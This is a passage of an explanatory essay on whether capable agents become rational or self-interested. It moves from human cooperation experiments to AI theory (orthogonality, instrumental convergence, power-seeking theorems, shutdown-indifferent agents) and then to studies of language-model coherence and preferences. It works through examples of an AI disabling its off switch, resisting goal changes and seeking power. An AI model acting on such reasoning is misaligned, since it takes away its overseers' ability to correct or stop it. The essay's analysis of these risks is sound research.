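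Some later experiments with stricter time limits have found that hurried people cooperate more, so the idea still has some support. But there is little reason to think that more time generally makes people more selfish. Thinking can help a person see what a stranger would do with the money as well as how to get more of it for herself.

### Are intelligent people more selfish?

Two people who will meet again have a selfish reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, both earn 48 if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But cooperating pays more if each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, so that the game lasts four rounds on average, and the other player cooperates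 until someone defects and then never cooperates again.

- Cooperate throughout: 48 × 4 = 192
- Defect from the start: 50 + 25 × 3 = 125

The defector gains 2 in the first round and then loses 23 in every round that follows.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos used games like this in "Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions" (2019). They sorted people into groups with higher and lower scores on Raven's Matrices, the pattern-completion test, and had the members of each group play many repeated games with one another. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. As they gained experience, only the more intelligent groups came to cooperate most of the time, so their members earned more.

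More intelligent players cooperated more when players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a larger loss later. Less intelligent players were also less consistent in carrying out a strategy, and one careless defection can wreck a profitable partnership. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes being kind and trusting, also increased cooperation, but its effect soon wore off.

This experiment is good evidence that intelligent people are better at cooperating when cooperation benefits them. It provides little evidence about whether they are kinder, because a perfectly selfish player who understood the game would also have cooperated. To test for kindness, researchers need games in which being kind leaves a player worse off.

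Studies of whether more intelligent people are more selfish have had mixed results. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2014) had 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs play a series of one-off games, looking for people who behaved like Edgeworth's economic man. They found 31 who never shared anything, and these people tended to have high IQs and to think carefully before they decided. But when Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, those who rated themselves better at maths also reported more altruism and trust. The first finding rests on only 31 people, and the second on what people said about themselves. Intelligence may help the few people who want to keep everything to do so without hesitating, but most intelligent people don't seem to want that.

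### Rational choices that cost the chooser

If unselfish people were irrational, their generosity should be inconsistent. James Andreoni and John Miller tested this in "Giving According to GARP" (2002), whose title refers to a standard test of whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. Each participant repeatedly divided tokens between herself and another person, and the value of a token to each of them changed between decisions.

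The test works like the one Choi and colleagues gave Dutch households, except that the second account belongs to someone else. A participant fails if she makes two different choices and, each time, could have had the result of the other choice with tokens left over.

About 98% of the 176 participants in this experiment made choices that fitted a stable set of preferences, or came very close, but only about a quarter were entirely selfish. Most participants were therefore consistent without being entirely selfish.

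The same distinction applies to choices that do a person serious harm. A hunger striker damages her health. If she believes on good evidence that her strike will free other prisoners, and she cares more about that than her health, she is acting against her own interest but not irrationally. Like the doctor who smokes, she would be irrational if she ignored evidence that the strike had failed, or carried on after concluding that she ought to stop.

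## Would a more capable AI agent become rational or self-interested by default?

An AI agent's goals, if it has any, come from how people build and train it, and its developers may not know exactly what those goals are. Theorists have therefore tried to predict how a very capable agent would behave even when its goals are unknown. Some hope that enough intelligence would lead the agent to good goals. Others expect it to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goals are, unless someone designs it not to.

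### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. On his view, a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's, could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

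The main argument that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals is that skill at planning can serve any goal. A chess engine that searches for ways to win could search just as well for ways to lose if a programmer reversed its scoring. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to become less intelligent may soon make itself so.

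We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises an argument that shows only that hostile goals are possible but treats them as probable. Bostrom is careful about this distinction in a footnote, but he also guesses that an AI that cares only about the digits of pi would be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. Developers now train models on vast amounts of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers. This training may not produce the goals developers intend, but the resulting goals aren't random either.

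### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

People who think AI could wipe out humanity often combine the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the two claims concern different kinds of intelligence. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape our control, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the argument uses "intelligence" in both senses, its conclusion doesn't follow.

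Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can think of that couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing against a child, for example, may decide that having fun together matters more than winning, and let the child win.

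In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that being able to consider an idea is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but is less likely to conclude that it is. The Go program could consider whether killing people is bad, and may correctly conclude that it isn't if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". It may also take "bad" to mean "causes suffering", correctly conclude that killing people is bad, and still have no reason to care.

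An agent needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and Häggström argues that it will use the goal it already has. An AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible would decide whether to switch to protecting ecosystems by predicting which choice leads to more paperclips. It would switch only in unusual situations, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changed its goal.

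I think Häggström is right that it is logically possible for an agent to understand a wide range of things and still use all of that understanding for one narrow purpose. But he stipulates that his paperclip maximiser has a single, perfectly clear goal. He suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't know clearly what those goals are. If training produces agents with vague or conflicting goals, those agents may revise their goals too, and not necessarily in ways we like.

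### Would a rational agent discover what is worth wanting?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, a sufficiently rational agent might discover that suffering is bad, much as it might discover a theorem, and stop making paperclips.

As Häggström points out, the hope that intelligence will make an AI agent moral depends on three claims: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them will make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Weakness of will is a reason to doubt the third, since people sometimes know what is right and don't do it.

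Bostrom has another reply, which works even if the realist is right about full rationality. He borrows Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning. Similarly, an AI could lack the ability to appreciate moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals.

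This reply leaves open that rationality and goals may be connected if "rationality" includes wanting the right things, but they aren't connected under the narrower meaning used here. The narrower meaning is also more useful for predicting danger, because an agent can do a great deal of harm with good planning alone.

Even if an AI discovered the moral truth and acted on it, as the realist hopes, the result might not be good for us. Häggström recounts that Bostrom later considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters. If so, such an AI might turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

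### The robot that can't fetch the coffee

Agents with very different final goals may still need some of the same things. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom calls his version instrumental convergence. The widely useful means he lists are staying in operation, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

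Russell's example is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to get the coffee to its owner, and that doing so is worth 1 to it. There is a 10% chance that the owner will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can disable the switch first, which would use up 0.01 worth of time and effort.

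- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch. If it also values leaving its owner in control at 0.2, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.10, so it does that instead. It also leaves the switch alone if a second robot is certain to bring the coffee whenever the first is off, because then it gets the full value of 1 without any effort.

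The second robot shows why this isn't self-interest. Russell's robot values staying on only as a means of getting the coffee delivered, whereas a self-interested robot would want to stay on for its own sake, no matter who brought the coffee. Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

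This offers little comfort to an owner trying to switch the robot off. The robot resists just as hard, and its reasons for resisting don't include any concern for people in its way. In one respect it may be harder to deal with than a self-interested robot, which might back down to save itself.

A modest goal doesn't always remove the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to repeatedly check that it counted correctly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing else to do and loses nothing by using resources, it has no reason to stop.

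Bostrom considers keeping one's goals even more fundamental than survival, because an agent whose goals will change tomorrow is less likely to achieve the ones it has today. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. That seems right when a goal simply lapses, but it is less convincing when an agent is deciding whether to let someone change its goal tomorrow, because the agent still has the old goal when it decides.

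### Intelligence without a survival instinct

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that people who fear power-hungry AI are projecting human psychology onto machines. People want to survive and get ahead of others because ancestors with those desires left more descendants. AI systems didn't evolve this way, and being good at solving problems doesn't make an agent want power.

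Bostrom agrees with nearly all of this. He also warns against assuming that AI has human motives, and Pinker's point that intelligence is separate from what one wants is close to the orthogonality thesis. But the two disagree about what follows. The coffee robot disables the switch even though it has no instinct to survive or dominate.

LeCun answered that argument when he debated Russell online in 2019. He said that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers could add more safeguards when they noticed a problem.

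The calculation above partly supports LeCun, since a modest value on leaving the owner in control was enough to change the robot's choice. But the argument is now about how well engineers will do their job rather than what intelligence brings with it. Adding a safeguard later also requires the agent to allow it, and an agent that wants to keep its current goals has a reason to refuse.

### Do most goals favour staying alive?

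*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the argument mathematically. It describes an environment as a set of states that an agent moves between by acting. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

A hypothetical robot can go left, where someone will switch it off for good, or right, where it can settle permanently in the kitchen or the garden. There are six ways to assign 1, 2 and 3 points to these three end states. Being off gets the 3 points in only two of them, so the best policy in the other four is to go right. With ten places on the right instead of two, being off would be best in only 1 in 11 arrangements.

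Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. Roughly, suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another action leads to. Then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that, under the conditions of one of their theorems, this holds however much the agent discounts future rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. So if the agent is maximising its long-run average reward, most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they are nothing like the game's usual scoring.

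The theorem shows that an agent doesn't need human-like instincts to avoid being shut down. But it applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real policies are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. "Most reward functions" also means most of those one could write down, not most of those a developer would choose. An agent trained with rewards doesn't necessarily end up with reward as its goal.

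### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks that the usual argument for instrumental convergence overlooks that an agent may have good reason not to pursue something that would help it achieve its goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would be irrational to upgrade itself first, because upgrading would delay the milk.

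Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices they would make rational. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to choose actions that give it more choices later and, at least in many situations, to keep its desires as they are.

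He doesn't find a general bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, up to three times in all. It has four possible plans:

1. Take the safe option at once.
2. Play once, then take the safe option.
3. Play twice, then take the safe option.
4. Play all three times.

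If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of these plans, there is a 75% chance that it will start by pulling the trigger. Doing so keeps more choices open but may kill the agent.

Gallow and Turner reach different conclusions partly because they count outcomes differently. In Turner's Pac-Man example, points depend on the state the agent is in, not on how it got there. Gallow lets the agent care about the route as well, so dying on the first shot and dying on the third are different outcomes, either of which it might want. The coffee robot is more like Turner's agent, because it wants coffee on the table and doesn't care which corridor it used. But its desire for coffee isn't random. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that how he assigns probabilities to desires is the best place to challenge his argument, and he asks critics what method they would use instead.

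### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, it can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the agent gives up nothing by surviving, survival is usually such an option, because a living agent can often do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

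Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases there may be no way to rank the options by power that predicts what an agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a 50% chance and leaves the others with a one-in-six chance each. The table shows each option's expected utility for two agents, if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

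| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which option an agent will take without knowing something about its goals.

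These differences matter less if an agent has a realistic chance of nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent that could take over the world than about one that has to compete with many others, for which seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

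An agent can also want power without wanting it very much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without destroying their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is reassuring only if the agent also gives weight to other people's welfare, and a pure paperclip maximiser gives it none.

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all assume a rational agent and ask what it would do, so their results can't show whether a more capable agent would become rational. The weak-willed lung specialist shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee rationality.

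### The money pump

Omohundro claimed that self-improving AI systems would express their goals as a utility function and try to act as economists expect rational agents to. One reason to believe this is that incoherent preferences can lead an agent to waste resources.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers.

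| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

The agent ends up with what it had at the start, but 3 poorer, and would make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. If developers keep selecting agents that waste less, the argument goes, preferences that allow this should disappear.

The simplest reply is that the agent could think ahead. If it accepts the second trade and gets B, it will go on to exchange B for A, so the second trade would amount to giving up C for A, which it doesn't want. It therefore stops after the first trade, having paid 1 for something it prefers. This defeats only the simple pump, though. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes sequences of offers that exploit agents with circular preferences even if they plan ahead.

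A more practical objection is that an agent may never receive these offers. Bostrom discusses a similar trap for people whose beliefs break the rules of probability, in which a clever bookmaker sells them a set of bets that is certain to lose. Someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by having a few incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of sorting them out. Training should therefore remove incoherence that makes an agent worse at its tasks, but may leave plenty of incoherence that has no such effect. Finding out how coherent current models are requires measuring them.

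### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, argued in 2018 that coherence by itself rules out almost no behaviour. For example, we can describe a robot that only twitches as maximising a utility function that gives 1 to any history of the world in which it twitches at every moment, and 0 to all others. We can also describe the agent in the money pump as maximising utility, if it values making those three trades in that order more than the 3 it pays.

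A utility function that we choose after seeing an agent's behaviour will always fit that behaviour. Treating the fit as evidence about the agent is the mistake that Butler and Sen found in the claim that everyone is selfish. A money pump is evidence that an agent is irrational only if we already know that the agent cares about something like money, and not about the trades themselves.

The AI researcher Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a force that pushes agents towards pursuing goals. An agent with inconsistent desires will keep losing things it cares about, so it has a reason to make those desires consistent. The force could be real even if it never produces a perfectly coherent agent. But it acts only on agents that already care about results, so it would not affect the twitching robot.

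Shah accepts that people may well build agents that pursue goals, because such agents are useful. A company that pays for an AI to fix its software won't keep one that makes a change, undoes it and makes it again. I find this a better reason than the money pump to expect capable agents to become more coherent, at least at the work people give them. It isn't a reason to expect them to become self-interested, because an agent can be perfectly coherent about fixing other people's software.

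### Avoiding losses without a complete set of preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in 2023. An expected-utility maximiser must have complete preferences, which means that given any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley argued that an agent can lack complete preferences and still avoid sure losses.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a camera and a watch, and still has none when €5 is added to the camera, although it prefers the camera with €5 to the camera alone. This agent has a gap in its preferences. If it were exactly indifferent between the camera and the watch, the extra €5 would make it prefer the camera to the watch.

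The gap in the agent's preferences could lose it money. The agent might trade the camera and €5 for the watch, and then trade the watch for the camera alone, leaving it €5 worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the camera with €5, it would then refuse the camera alone and keep the watch. This rule prevents the loss without removing the gap.

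Critics object that this rule makes the agent's choice depend on its past. An agent that had found the watch in a drawer could accept the same trade. Gustafsson argues that options an agent can no longer have shouldn't affect what it is rational to do next. That may be right about ideal rationality, but it's no reason to expect training to remove the rule, since an agent that follows it never wastes money.

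John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a more serious problem in 2023, which is that an agent with gaps may miss out on gains even if it avoids losses. Suppose it has two goals, no rate of exchange between them, and a habit of refusing any change that harms either. Half of its opportunities would give the first goal 10 and cost the second 1, and the other half would do the reverse. It refuses them all and gains nothing. If it committed itself in advance to accepting them all, each goal would gain an average of

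0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

An agent that makes this commitment acts as if it had a rate of exchange, so the gap has closed, at least for these trades. This doesn't prove that every gap would close. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own theorems, but remains sceptical that agents must adopt it to avoid sure losses.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make it easier to switch off. An agent with no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one would have no reason to give up anything to disable its switch. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to pursue their goals well for as long as they ran, without favouring a longer run over a shorter one. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, a more capable agent may find that closing the gap serves its other goals, which would give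 it a reason to interfere with the switch.

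## Do AI models that reason better act more rationally?

Most theories about very capable agents assume that they will be rational. Researchers have begun to test this in language models, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that the mistakes of larger models are often less consistent than those of smaller ones, while others found that larger models have more consistent preferences. A few have looked for cases where a model works out the best action but does something else.

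### The hot mess theory

People are the most intelligent animals we know of, but we keep changing our goals and undermining our own plans. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) therefore doubted that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal single-mindedly. He proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

He tested this with a small survey of scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the theory. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

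This evidence reflects the judgments of 11 people. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that we may call a clever animal incoherent because we don't understand what it is doing. For example, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but have reasons that are harder to guess.

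A less coherent agent can achieve more than a more coherent one if it is capable enough. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 30% of 100 units of capability would therefore be more effective than one that applies 80% of 10 units, since it applies 30 units rather than 8.

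### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used measurements instead of a survey. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into bias (how far its average answer is from the right one) and variance (how much its answers differ from one another).

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when its mistakes aren't biased in any direction.

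The calculation is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether the model's code works. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that a perfect model averages 1. Hägele and colleagues had each model attempt every task 30 times. These are the results for a single test that the code passes in some of the attempts:

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
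|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a set of questions, they divided the total variance by the total error. They used a different formula for multiple-choice questions, but it also separates a consistent bias towards a wrong answer from scatter in the answers.

The two kinds of mistake suggest different dangers. An AI with a consistent bias might work steadily towards something nobody wanted. Hägele and colleagues compare inconsistent failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

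### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In mid-2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were recent at the time, and the Qwen3 family, which anyone can download. Most of these are reasoning models, trained to write out long working before they answer. They answered graduate-level science questions and general-knowledge questions, repaired real software, and said what they would do in situations relevant to AI safety. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question.

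In every setting, the models' errors were less consistent on questions they reasoned about for longer. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between answers A and B on almost every attempt.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Even so, long reasoning may be a symptom of inconsistency rather than its cause, because a model may reason longer when it is already unsure. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

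Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging four cut it to about a quarter. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average over other attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

### Are larger models less consistent?

On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as consistent as the smaller models' or less so, though the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 family didn't.

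A rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose a developer replaces a small model with a larger one:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

The larger model's answers vary half as much, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because its bias fell even further. The programming example has the same problem, because error-incoherence on a single test always equals the pass rate. A model that passes 27 times out of 30 therefore looks more incoherent than one that passes 15 times.

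In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a sharper version of this problem in the multiple-choice formula. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code.

| The model's nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 100% |
| Four right, the rest split three and two between the wrong options | 99.7% |
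| Three for each option, as if at random | 94% |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 12.5% |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score for incoherence, above one that answers at random. In the formula, a model's most common answer makes up almost all of its average. If that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance, however small the error is. As models improve, their most common answer is right more often, so error-incoherence can rise even while their answers become steadier.

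Graham and colleagues then went back to the original data with four simpler measures:

- how varied the model's answers to a question are
- how often two attempts at a question disagree
- how often an attempt departs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

The largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. So there is little reason to think larger models are more erratic on a given question.

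The result about long reasoning is harder to dismiss. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest. Lower accuracy should have reduced their error-incoherence, but it rose. People also give models longer tasks as the models improve, so a better model may still fail unpredictably on them.

The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects more to the conclusions than to the formula. A superintelligent AI might hardly ever make a mistake and still score as highly incoherent if nearly all of its small remaining error was variance. The score would not show whether its goals were safe. In a reply below the critique, the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of long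 tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

One commenter on the critique defends the idea behind the survey with the example of Google, which was probably more coherent when it had ten employees. Today it has projects that compete with each other and waste effort, but it can do far more. That is a reasonable use of the word "coherent", but a company that is less coherent in this sense can still be a serious threat to its competitors.

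Hägele and colleagues also accept that their tasks had clear and well-chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may learn to pursue it very consistently.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and checked whether one set of utilities could explain the choices.

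They allowed for some randomness by treating the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a number. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the number in brackets is about 1.41, and the model should pick *x* about 92% of the time.

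This worked better for larger models. The largest ones had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas random choices would produce them a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

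However, Mazeika and colleagues also found that as models got larger, their choices between money now and money later fit hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Hyperbolic discounting can make people reverse their plans. The researchers didn't test for such reversals in the models, but a model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail to stick to its plans.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues compare a model's choices across different questions, none of which has a right answer. Hägele and colleagues compare repeated answers to one question that does have a right answer. In the same way, a person can have a stable ranking of holiday destinations and still make careless mistakes in arithmetic.

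The two methods also treat randomness differently. When Mazeika and colleagues test how well their utilities predict a model's choices, they record a model that picks the parrot 60 times out of 100 as preferring the parrot, and the other 40 choices don't count against it. Hägele and colleagues measure this kind of variation, but only where there is a right answer.

### Does a model act on its preferences?

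Forcing a model to choose can make it seem to have preferences it lacks. Graham and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option to questions about whether to save people of one nationality or another, and GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time. Graham and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar improved the option a model had picked by adding more of whatever made it attractive. Models at every level of capability often failed to pick the improved version.

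Even without cycles, a model's choices may not come from a single ranking. Suppose it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise for every option, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without producing a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations in every model and set of questions it covers, more than any single ranking with this kind of noise can explain. Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, so their statistical model could account for some of these violations. Even so, a low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of a single set of goals than it first appears.

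Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect what a model does. They first repeated the preference test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities they calculated predicted 94% of the choices they had held back for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would pay for an outcome such as saving a number of lives in some country. Each task came in two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low.

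Other models then judged which piece of work was better, without knowing what the prompt had promised.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

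The first result, from 8,400 pairs, is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. Simple encouragement improved the models' work, which shows they could do better, but promising them an outcome they preferred did not improve it.

If a human writer said she would much rather save 100 lives than 10 but worked equally hard for either, she would seem not to mean it, unless she doubted the promise or always did her best. The models weren't always doing their best, but they may have treated the competition as fiction. The results don't rule out that models act on their preferences elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations. Still, coherent answers to "A or B?" questions don't establish that a model has goals it will work for.

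### Do models share human biases?

In early tests, language models that are now obsolete made some of the same mistakes as people. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 often gave the tempting wrong answer to new problems like the bat and ball, while the ChatGPT models that followed it mostly answered correctly. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found in 2024 that models' mistakes on classic reasoning problems often weren't the ones people make. Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide, much as Choi and colleagues did with Dutch households. It was more consistent than the human participants, but it became less consistent when the researchers presented the prices in an unusual way.

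Graham and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked 20 short questions, each in three versions that should have the same answer. One question asked whether black is due at roulette after eight reds in a row. In one version the user insisted that it was, and in another that it wasn't. Another question asked whether someone who tests positive for a rare disease is likely to have it. The researchers collected 20 answers to each version and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort them into groups that contradicted each other.

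Each of the 16 standard models took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. Framing sways people far more easily. But most of the questions are about well-known myths, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory, which the models must have seen corrected many times in training. Consistent answers can also be wrong.

The main experiment used 175 questions that should leave little room for doubt or indifference. In one, a user who has had four beers asks whether it's fine to drive home. Graham and colleagues measured how divided a model's 20 answers were with

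H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that take position *k*. If 18 answers say no and 2 say yes, H is about 0.33. If all 20 agree, it is 0. The 16 standard models averaged 0.06, and gave 20 compatible answers to between 71% and 94% of the questions.

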